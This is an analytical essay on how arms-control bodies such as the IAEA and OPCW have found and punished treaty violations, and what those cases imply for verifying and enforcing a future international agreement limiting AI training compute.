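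The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. Either decision needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China. The Council may also ignore a case.

### Five states and two near misses

Iraq was already under sanctions when it was found non-compliant. The UN Security Council had imposed them in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Inspectors with far greater powers than usual then uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that ordinary safeguards had missed. In July the IAEA's Board found Iraq non-compliant by 31 votes to 1, with only Iraq voting against.

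Iraq also shows how hard it can be to end a punishment. By 1997 the inspectors had a coherent picture of the old nuclear programme and saw no significant conflict with Iraq's own account. Findlay reports that the United States resisted any finding that came close to clearing Iraq, because other Council members could have used it to argue for lifting sanctions. The chemical, biological and missile files still had real gaps, but Iraq had less reason to help close them if progress on the nuclear file earned it nothing. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no active programmes, but the Council did not remove the last weapons-related sanctions until December 2010.

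Romania and Libya reported their own violations. In 1992 Romania's new government told the agency that the communist regime had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium, a tiny amount, and asked for an inspection. In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, which included more than a decade of work on uranium enrichment and documents on bomb design. The Board found both countries in breach but reported them to the Council "for information purposes", and it commended Libya for the steps it was taking. Libya had wanted reassurance that no Council member would treat the report as grounds for an attack. Other governments hoped Iran would notice that Libya had been treated well after confessing.

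That reassurance lasted until 2011, when NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to make Libya easier to invade. A state that confesses has to trust both the governments that promise leniency and their successors.

North Korea's case followed the procedure in the Statute fairly closely, but for years this had almost no effect. The country's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. Within months, samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to a hidden waste tank. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April 1993 the Board found it non-compliant by 28 votes to 2, with China, which could veto action in the Council, voting against. The Council did not pass a resolution until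 11 May and, because of Chinese opposition, only called on North Korea to comply.

The agency's own Board imposed the first penalty in June 1994, suspending all non-medical assistance after North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that obstructed the inspectors. North Korea left the agency three days later. The United States then negotiated a freeze on the main plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in February 2003 the Board reported it to the Council again. The Council still could not agree on a response. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

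Few governments pushed hard to hold Syria to account. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Seven months later the United States told the agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor that was not yet running. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, and it never let them return. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, suspected that Western governments were reluctant to press Syria because they hoped to draw it away from Iran. In June 2011, after the agency had concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor", the Board found Syria non-compliant by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. The Israeli raid had ended the project almost four years earlier, but it had also destroyed much of the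 evidence.

Two other states broke their agreements but were not found in non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000 and had experimented with separating plutonium in the early 1980s. Its government said it had not known, though it had refused requests to visit the laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003. The US ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting to the Council, and the Board passed no resolution. Egypt's case ended the same way in 2005, after what the Director General called repeated failures to report nuclear material and facilities. Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department at the time, later called the South Korean decision an unfortunate precedent with partly political motives (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, 2009).

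### Iran and the sanctions nobody could veto

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed hidden nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency waited three years, while France, Germany and Britain negotiated with Iran, before it found Iran non-compliant on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The three countries had wanted the Board to report Iran to the UN Security Council at once, but dropped the demand because Russia and China objected. The Board reported Iran in February 2006. Iran then ignored an order to suspend enrichment, and in December 2006 the Council imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour.

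Sanctions did not quickly change Iran's behaviour. Iran did not comply with most of what the UN Security Council's resolutions required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. It accepted strict limits only in 2015, in a deal with the five permanent Council members and Germany that offered to lift the sanctions. By then the United States and the EU had added much heavier penalties on Iranian oil and banks, so the UN measures were only part of the reason Iran agreed.

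Western governments feared that if Iran cheated on the nuclear deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so the deal included a mechanism, known as snapback, to restore the old ones. Any party to the deal could tell the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. The sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not stop them. Expiring chip licences also make the penalty automatic unless someone acts to prevent it.

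The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. Iran reduced its compliance as the American sanctions intensified (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions in 2020, but most Security Council members replied that it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

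On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The draft resolution quoted by PBS concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

The attack was not really a penalty for the finding. Israel had been preparing it for months, and its most important targets were enrichment plants Iran had declared, which inspectors were still visiting. Inspectors had accounted for the uranium at those plants far better than for anything at the undeclared sites. The agency's Director General had long said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, and he told the Board that such attacks had serious consequences for safeguards as well as for safety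 (IAEA, 2025).

After the bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The agency had estimated before the attack that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, but it could no longer say where all of it was. FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, reports that inspectors' access to most of Iran's 22 nuclear sites was restricted for more than a year. The bombing set back the enrichment programme, but outsiders knew much less afterwards about what remained of it.

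France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback against Iran on 28 August. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return for six months also won four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Six resolutions were restored, according to Kitsell (2025), Britain's ambassador to the agency. Snapback worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China would have vetoed new sanctions. But both countries declared the restored sanctions legally void, and snapback cannot make them cut off trade with Iran.

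Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board demanded that Iran give access to its nuclear sites and account for its missing uranium, but did not report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Board did so on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Express Tribune (2026) names the United States, Britain, France and Germany as the sponsors. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely.

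The report to the Council carried little further threat, since the old sanctions were back and the bombing had already happened. Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access to the sites impossible, while its president said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, reports that Iran also asked the agency's General Conference to consider a ban on attacking nuclear sites under safeguards. The request plainly serves Iran's interests, but it also raises the fair question of why any state should show inspectors its most valuable sites if doing so helps an enemy find them.

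### Syria and the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects member states. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and Wasil and colleagues note that the accused member may not refuse. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

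Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out three levels of response. The Conference of all members can restrict or suspend a violator's rights. If the violation could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. In especially grave cases, it can also bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If members cannot reach consensus, the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no member has a veto.

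Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people, and perhaps more than 1,400, in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syrian forces, but then agreed with Russia that Syria would instead join the convention and surrender its stockpile. By June 2014 an international operation had removed all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. Few of the threats of force described in this section achieved as much. But the agreement punished nobody for Ghouta, and Syria's declaration was incomplete.

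Chemical attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify who was responsible. A year later the team blamed the Syrian government for two attacks and the Islamic State group for another. The United States sanctioned 18 Syrian officials in January 2017, but in February Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions. On 4 April sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and three days later American missiles hit the airbase from which Washington said the attack had been launched.

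Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the team blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. It cast two more vetoes in November, and the investigation ended. Russia said the team had done poor work and had not properly visited the scene. But Russia had voted to create the team, and turned against it only after the team's findings had begun to implicate Syria, its ally.

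The convention's members then gave the job of identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. The Conference approved this in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. This was the first such suspension under the convention.

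The suspension was a nearly symbolic penalty. It came almost eight years after the Ghouta attack, and losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government that had survived two rounds of Western missile strikes. In 2023 the Conference also recommended that members restrict trade in certain chemicals and equipment with Syria. The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 changed Syria's position. The new authorities admitted inspectors and promised to help find and destroy whatever remained of the chemical weapons program.

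### When the accused is a great power

In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare. OPCW teams have since confirmed tear gas in samples from the front line, but they had no mandate to identify who used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said Russian use of chemical agents was widespread and increasing. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using such weapons.

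The penalties so far have come from outside the convention's formal procedure. The United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned Russian military units and officials over the alleged attacks. Russia also failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023, an outcome that required neither a finding of a violation nor a two-thirds majority. The members could in theory suspend Russia's rights as they did Syria's, but many of them have more to lose from offending Russia than they did from offending Syria.

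New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had no outside enforcer. Wasil and colleagues describe how the United States found Russia in breach in January 2023 for refusing inspections. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. This was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, since each side withheld only what it was no longer receiving. Both said they would keep to the limits on warheads, though neither could properly check the other. The treaty expired in February 2026.

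### The cases side by side

The table includes only penalties imposed after a finding, so it leaves out Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. For Syria's chemical weapons, the finding is the joint team's first report blaming the government.

| Case | Finding | Time to first penalty | Who acted | What stopped or slowed action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Already under UN sanctions | Security Council | Little at first | Programme dismantled, sanctions lasted until 2010 |
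| Romania | June 1992 | No penalty | Nobody | It had confessed | Settled at once |
| North Korea | April 1993 | 14 months for loss of aid, 13½ years for UN sanctions | IAEA Board, then Security Council | Chinese opposition | Built nuclear weapons |
| Libya | March 2004 | No penalty | Nobody | It had confessed | Programme removed |
| Iran, first finding | September 2005 | 15 months | Security Council | Russian and Chinese objections, European talks | 2015 deal, which later collapsed |
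| Syria, reactor | June 2011 | No penalty after the finding | Israel, in 2007 | Russian and Chinese opposition | Reactor destroyed, questions unanswered for years |
| Syria, chemical weapons | August 2016 | 5 months for US sanctions, 4 years 8 months for loss of vote | United States, then OPCW members | Russian and Chinese vetoes | New government began cooperating after December 2024 |
| Iran, second finding | June 2025 | 3½ months | France, Germany and Britain, through snapback | Russia and China reject the sanctions | Inspectors shut out of bombed sites |

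The earlier calculation of deterrence used an invented figure of 30 per cent for the chance of a sanction once investigators had identified the violator. North Korea, Iran and Syria each resisted a finding by the Board while not under UN sanctions over their weapons, and one of the three faced such sanctions within two years. Three cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that 30 per cent was not too pessimistic.

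### Evidence, allies and vetoes

Russia and China's change of position on Iran is the clearest sign that evidence alone does not decide these cases. They voted for sanctions in 2006 but opposed even a report to the Security Council in 2026. In between, the evidence that Iran was not cooperating had grown stronger, because it was refusing inspectors access to its bombed enrichment plants. The biggest change was in Russia and China's relations with the West, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had a better argument than before, because some of Iran's accusers or their allies had bombed the sites that Iran was closing to inspectors.

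South Korea and Romania had both handled milligrams of material and reported it to the agency. The Board found Romania non-compliant, which did Romania no harm because its former rulers were responsible. It made no such finding against South Korea, which had a weaker excuse because it had turned inspectors away, but was an American ally and did not want to appear on a list with Iran and North Korea. The six formal findings therefore probably understate the effect of alliances, because a well-connected state may never be found non-compliant.

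In Syria's case, stronger evidence seems to have led Russia to use its veto. While the joint team had named nobody, Russia could support it without harming its ally. Once the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed sanctions and attacked the investigators' credibility. A government that plans to protect a violator has good reason to discredit the inspectors before they report, especially if the proof is likely to be strong.

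Evidence had more effect where no state held a veto. The OPCW's members suspended Syria a year after their own team had identified its air force as responsible for chemical attacks. More than half of the states voting or abstaining supported the decision, but 34 abstained. Many of these may have abstained because the violation did not threaten them, as Roberts would expect, and some doubted the evidence.

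Support for findings on the IAEA Board fell from 31 votes against Iraq to 28 against North Korea, 22 against Iran and 17 against Syria. Findlay takes the trend as evidence that the Board has become more political. But the cases differed. Iraq had just lost a war and had few friends, and after the 2003 invasion several governments distrusted American claims about weapons. The 23 votes to report Iran in September 2026 suggest that the decline was not permanent. Governments can also judge a refusal of access more easily than a disputed account of old experiments. Carlson (2022) notes in *IAEA safeguards* that the Board may find a state non-compliant for refusing to cooperate, without proof that it diverted any material.

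In most of the cases that ended well, the violator consented to the outcome. Romania invited the inspectors in, Libya handed over its equipment, and Syria gave up most of its chemical stockpile. In 1981, the agency told the Board that it could no longer verify that fuel was staying in civilian use at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Findlay reports that both countries agreed to extra safeguards within nine months, without any finding of non-compliance.

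Governments rarely consented without pressure. Syria agreed while American warships were within range. Libya had been under sanctions for years, and it announced its decision to disarm nine months after the invasion of Iraq. In Romania, and later in Syria, a new government had no reason to defend what the old one had done. Iraq is the main exception to disarmament by consent, because the Security Council imposed disarmament on it after a military defeat.

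### What carries over to AI

An AI agreement that left penalties to a body with vetoes could also find violations and fail to punish them. Snapback is the most promising remedy in these cases. The agreement's members could require regular votes to continue trade in advanced chips, so that a deadlock would cut off supplies instead of protecting the violator. But Russia and China accepted snapback because it applied to Iran. The United States and China would have to accept it for themselves, and each would worry that the other might trigger it in bad faith.

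Protecting attribution from a veto is easier. The OPCW's members did it with one vote under an existing convention. An AI agreement could let its technical body name the party responsible for a violation without approval from the governing council. Under MIRI's draft agreement, however, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A published finding would give other governments, chip makers and cloud providers a basis for acting on their own, though it would not stop a training run by itself.

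The South Korean case resembles that of the cold store, if the store's owner deceived the government. South Korea dismissed staff and created a new oversight body, and the agency kept inspecting until it was satisfied. A treaty body could likewise let a government punish its own company, as long as inspectors could check that the violation had stopped. But a government that had secretly approved the project might also blame its scientists.

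Iran's experience suggests that declaring data centres could expose them to attack. A list of their locations, power supplies and chips would help an attacker as much as an inspector. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a model's weights, but they can't hide a building that draws 100 megawatts. If rivals bombed declared sites, the owner could move any surviving chips and stop sending attestations, just as Iran stopped reporting on its uranium. A promise not to attack sites that are passing their checks would give states a reason to declare them, but it would work only if states chose to keep it.

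Other parts of the record depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. The NPT mostly restrains states without nuclear weapons, and the five states it allows to keep them can veto punishment by the UN Security Council. The countries most likely to seriously violate an AI agreement are those with the most chips, so New START and the accusations against Russia are closer precedents than Libya. Chemical attacks leave visible victims, and most armies can do without the weapons, whereas a secret training run may hurt nobody at first and its owner may expect a decisive advantage from it. A company can also wipe its training logs in an afternoon, while inspectors could still collect uranium particles at the Syrian site nine months after it was bombed.

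Losing access to new chips would hurt a frontier AI developer far more than losing IAEA aid hurt North Korea, at least if the developer's state could not make good chips itself. The IAEA had almost nothing that North Korea needed, so suspending aid achieved little beyond driving the country out of the agency.

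## What a failed or missing proof establishes

A failed cryptographic check shows only that the proof was invalid. This gives inspectors far less to go on than the uranium particles in Syria, from which they could infer what a destroyed building had contained. Compliant data centres will sometimes fail such checks, and a cheating operator can offer the same explanations. How strongly a failure suggests cheating depends mostly on how often equipment malfunctions and staff make honest mistakes.

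### Failed, refused and missing proofs

A proof fails if the verifier's software rejects it. An operator refuses a proof if it openly declines to supply one or to admit inspectors. If nothing arrives by the deadline, the proof is missing, and the verifier cannot yet tell whether a machine broke down or the operator stopped it.

| What the verifier sees | Innocent causes | Guilty causes |
|---|---|---|
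| A rerun doesn't match the log | Different software version, batch size or chip, or faulty memory | Different model or data, or extra work hidden among the declared jobs |
| A signature is invalid | Expired key or botched update | Forged key or altered software |
| No proof arrives | Crash, power cut, or a rival's attack on the network | Chips switched to undeclared work |
| A registered chip never reports | Lost shipment, warehouse stock, or a chip scrapped after a fault | Diversion to a hidden site |
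| The operator refuses access | Fear of spying | A violation to hide |

Cheating will probably show up more often as a missing proof than as a failed one. Someone who knows a statement is false has almost no chance of proving it, and a failed attempt would only draw attention, so it is safer to submit nothing and blame a crashed server. The exception is a random replay of the training log, because the operator cannot choose which stretch the verifier reruns.

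Nobody has to ask whether a machine caused a refusal. As in the cold-store example, a treaty can treat the refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could also presume that the operator has broken the underlying rule, but that is riskier because a military laboratory might keep a rival's inspectors out to protect secrets unrelated to a training cap.

### Why honest machines disagree

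Computers round the results of most additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. On AI chips, the order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). The differences are tiny, but they can change a word in the model's output. *Sable* (2026), which presents a method for proving inference, notes that one changed word changes everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs.

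One response is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) proposes a tolerance for each operation in the model. Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance by experiment. The verifier measures how much honest machines' results differ from its own, then flags anything outside that range. When both sides use the same random seed, over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, and 300 tokens are enough to distinguish a model from a cheaper, compressed version almost perfectly. But when the researchers counted two types of chip as honest, the permitted range widened, and a small change in one model's settings became harder to detect.

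An operator can also hide cheating within the permitted range. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) warns that unexplained rounding differences give operators plausible deniability. An operator could use them to hide messages in a model's output or to slip extra work into a batch.

Cankaya would remove the tolerance, so that a rerun would either match exactly or not. In tests on Nvidia chips, reruns matched bit for bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. The only true randomness came from a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Most of the settings that must match rarely change, so the operator would have to log only one extra number per step, the batch size.

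An exact test still fails if the operator logs the wrong software version. In Cankaya's tests, major library updates changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, so one careless log entry could make an honest operator's work fail by a wide margin.

Faulty chips can cause wrong answers, but Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing two older studies that found between one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. A site with 20,000 chips runs for 14.4 million chip-hours a month, so even the higher rate implies less than one error a month if each chip counts as one device.

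Machines break down much more often than they miscalculate. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and attributed about 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. It attributed only six to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Faulty hardware should therefore cause many more missing proofs than failed ones.

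Software bugs and expired keys can cause many checks to fail without a deliberate violation. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that affected Anthropic's service for weeks before the company noticed, and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A company with such a bug could repeatedly fail checks while believing that it was following the rules. Expired keys can also affect many sites at once. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. If a hundred data centres fail in the same minute, a shared fault is a much better explanation than a hundred simultaneous violations.

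### What the tiny error rate leaves out

Cryptographers can make the chance that a false statement passes as small as one in 2^100, or roughly one in 10^30. A verifier can use this figure to judge how far to trust a successful proof, but it does not measure how often honest operators fail. If expired keys and crashed servers cause one honest facility in 1,000 to fail, the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, however strong the cryptography is.

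*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a scheme for auditing AI services, gives a false-alarm rate of zero for most types of attack. This holds only if honest providers make no mistakes and their equipment has no faults. For example, if a provider alters training data after the customer has fingerprinted it, the fingerprints no longer match. They would also fail to match if a disk corrupted a file or an engineer loaded last week's version.

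### How likely cheating is after a failure

Suppose that one facility in 1,000 is cheating, that a check catches 95 per cent of cheats, and that 0.1 per cent of honest facilities fail it. Among a million facilities, 950 of the 1,000 cheats would fail, and so would 999 of the 999,000 honest facilities. About 49 per cent of the facilities that failed (950 of 1,949) would therefore be cheating. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, 9,990 honest facilities would fail, and that share would drop to about 9 per cent.

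Even if the first check caught every cheat, the chance that a facility failing it had cheated would rise only from 49 to 50 per cent. A second check helps much more. If it has the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first check's, about one of the 999 honest facilities would fail again, compared with about 902 of the 950 cheats. The chance that a facility failing both checks had cheated is then 99.9 per cent.

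Simply repeating the test does not provide this independence, because an expired key or a wrong version number will cause the same failure again. The value of the second check depends on how often honest facilities that failed once also fail the second time:

| Honest facilities that fail again | Chance of cheating after two failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent checks) | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% |
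| 50% | 64% |
| 95% (as often as cheats fail) | 49% |

In the last row, honest facilities fail the second check as often as cheats do, so it adds no information. A useful second check needs different equipment and software, and preferably a different kind of evidence, such as a current reading after a failed replay.

False-alarm rates also mean little without a time period. If inspectors ran a daily check with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, and each day's errors were independent, about 31 per cent of honest facilities would fail at least once in a year. Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. Ansari found in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as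 AI training.

Governments may also start with different suspicions. If an ally thought the chance of cheating was one in 10,000 before the check, one failure at the 0.1 per cent rate would raise it to about 9 per cent. A rival that started at one in ten would end at 99 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same failed proof, but only the rival would want to punish the suspected violation.

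### A yes-or-no answer hides the cause

In an ordinary inspection, an inspector who finds a discrepancy can read the records around it, but privacy-preserving checks are designed to hide those records. Baker and colleagues note that a compliance test leaks the least information if it outputs only yes or no. An inspector who gets a "no" cannot tell whether the cause is a wrong version number or a substituted model. A longer output would help identify the cause, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

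*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that these problems make one another worse. More assurance can expose valuable information, limits on exposure leave doubt, and domestic opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand still more assurance. Each false alarm also gives the verifier a reason to ask for more assurance. A rival that wanted a developer's secrets could benefit from false alarms, or even cause them by attacking the developer's network.

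Operators could prepare for a failed proof by keeping a diagnostic record with each proof, listing software versions, batch sizes and known faults. They would publish only a cryptographic hash of the record, then reveal the record itself if the proof failed. This would prevent them from inventing an excuse afterwards, but they could still record a false one when they created the proof.

*Verde* (2025) describes another way to limit disclosure. When two parties get different results from the same AI program, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that operation. The method fixes the order of additions so that all machines running the program correctly get the same result. It could reduce a dispute over a month of training to a single calculation, although the inputs to that calculation might still reveal something about the model.

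### Chips that never report

The 4,000 chips in the cold store are only one in 5,000 of the world's 20 million frontier chips. Shippers, warehouses and repair shops could plausibly lose track of that many. But innocent losses should be scattered among many buyers, so 4,000 chips missing from one trading firm's orders would be much more suspicious than 4,000 missing worldwide.

Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to reduce innocent gaps in the register. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and chips would log when they were switched off so that owners could explain those periods. Inspectors would also visit at random to confirm that owners still had their chips. If 1 per cent of a large site's chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 100 at random would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip, and one who asked to see 300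 would have a 95 per cent chance.

A missing proof matters less if the chips it should have covered could not have done much computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At the speed assumed earlier, reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours. If a site with 20,000 chips accounts for 97 per cent of a month's work, 432,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few. A similar gap the next month would bring the total to 864,000, which is enough. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps instead of excusing each month separately.

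An operator could exploit this accounting because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. It could claim more repetition than it needed and use the spare computation for undeclared work. Limits on the connections between chips avoid this problem, because poorly connected chips cannot take part in one large training run whatever the operator claims.

### From a rerun to a penalty

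Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, from a request for clarification to a precautionary pause or a partial penalty. For failed and missing proofs, the stages could look like this:

| Step | What happens | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The operator repeats the proof by a deadline | The operator supplies a valid proof or reports a fault |
| Second method | The verifier collects a different kind of evidence | The verifier shows that the two methods are unlikely to share a fault |
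| Limited disclosure | The operator opens the relevant logs on a neutral computer | The operator explains the failure, since it holds the records |
| On-site visit | Inspectors count chips and examine seals | The verifier shows that a violation is more likely than not |
| Provisional limits | Some chips stop for a few days | The verifier shows that waiting is dangerous, and the operator can end the pause by resolving the doubt |
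| Penalty | The operator loses money, chips or access | The accuser proves the violation almost beyond doubt |

The standards for a visit and a penalty follow Tucker's *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001). He argues that evidence making a violation more likely than not may justify a public expression of concern or a challenge inspection, but that sanctions need evidence close to the criminal standard of proof. On the earlier numbers, one failure at the 0.1 per cent rate falls just short of the lower standard, and two independent failures probably meet the higher one.

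If an operator openly refuses to provide a proof, the accuser can skip some of these steps. Once the deadline has passed, the accuser can easily prove the refusal and ask for the penalty attached to it. Punishing the operator for a hidden training run would still require evidence of the run.

### When more evidence does not settle the matter

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes the search for confirmation. The satellite was more than two years past its design life. Air-sampling flights found no fallout, and a report of fallout in New Zealand's rain proved to be a false alarm.

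That October, the physicist Richard Garwin said he would bet two to one on a nuclear explosion. A CIA-sponsored panel thought the signals were consistent with one. A White House panel that included Garwin later decided that the flash was probably not nuclear. Naval researchers then analysed underwater sounds that suggested it was a nuclear test. *The Vela Incident* describes a 2017 study that also found the flash consistent with a nuclear explosion, but the question remains open.

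Garwin's original odds imply a 67 per cent chance of a test, enough for an inspection under Tucker's lower standard but not for sanctions. Investigators also had no firm evidence of who was responsible, though they suspected Israel, South Africa or both. President Carter had a political reason to prefer a natural explanation, because a finding against Israel could have endangered the peace treaty with Egypt he had just helped negotiate. An AI agreement could reduce such pressure by specifying in advance which second method follows each kind of failure and who carries it out.

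Two years after the flash, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a toxic yellow rain, and American tests had found the poisons in some samples. But refugees had collected most of the samples, and there were no reliable records of who handled them afterwards. British scientists later tested about 50 environmental samples and 20 of blood and urine, and found none of the poisons. Critics proposed that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Defenders of the charge replied that the poisons could have broken down during months of storage.

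Tucker concludes that any remaining uncertainty should come from the limits of careful science, not from a sloppy investigation. Cryptography can help, because signed and time-stamped logs show whether anyone has altered them since. The damage from a mistake can last for decades. Roberts reports that the episode led many American allies to distrust later US evidence, though he adds that some governments must find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

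### Private explanations and rationed visits

Cold War treaties set up bodies where governments could raise doubts before making accusations. Roberts lists several, including the Standing Consultative Commission, created in 1972 for the first strategic arms agreements. Soviet delegates complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the work inside from satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. American delegates complained about tests of a Soviet air-defence radar, and the tests stopped. Neither government had to confess to a violation. The commission could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but most failed AI proofs would be more like the dispute over the silo shelters, and engineers could often resolve them by comparing version numbers.

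On-site inspections are harder to agree on. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismic measurements. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

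A similar quota for AI would depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 facilities, one of which is cheating, and each is checked once a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors should expect about two failures a year, one innocent and one guilty, so seven visits would be more than enough. At 1 per cent, they should expect about 11 failures, and four would go without a visit. Governments that reduced false alarms by improving their software and record-keeping could therefore accept fewer inspections with no more doubt about compliance.

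### When the accused has to explain

*Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) covers more than 400 inspections in Iraq. Blix's inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, apart from a few empty chemical munitions. But an Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix warned against concluding that the chemicals existed, while insisting that Iraq either hand them over or provide credible evidence that they were gone.

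Iraq said it had destroyed banned materials in 1991 without inspectors present. It proposed technical tests to confirm the amounts of anthrax and nerve-agent ingredients, but Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure what Iraq had poured into the ground. It also offered the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemicals. After the invasion, UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported that Blix still thought it unjustified to conclude that items existed because they were unaccounted for.

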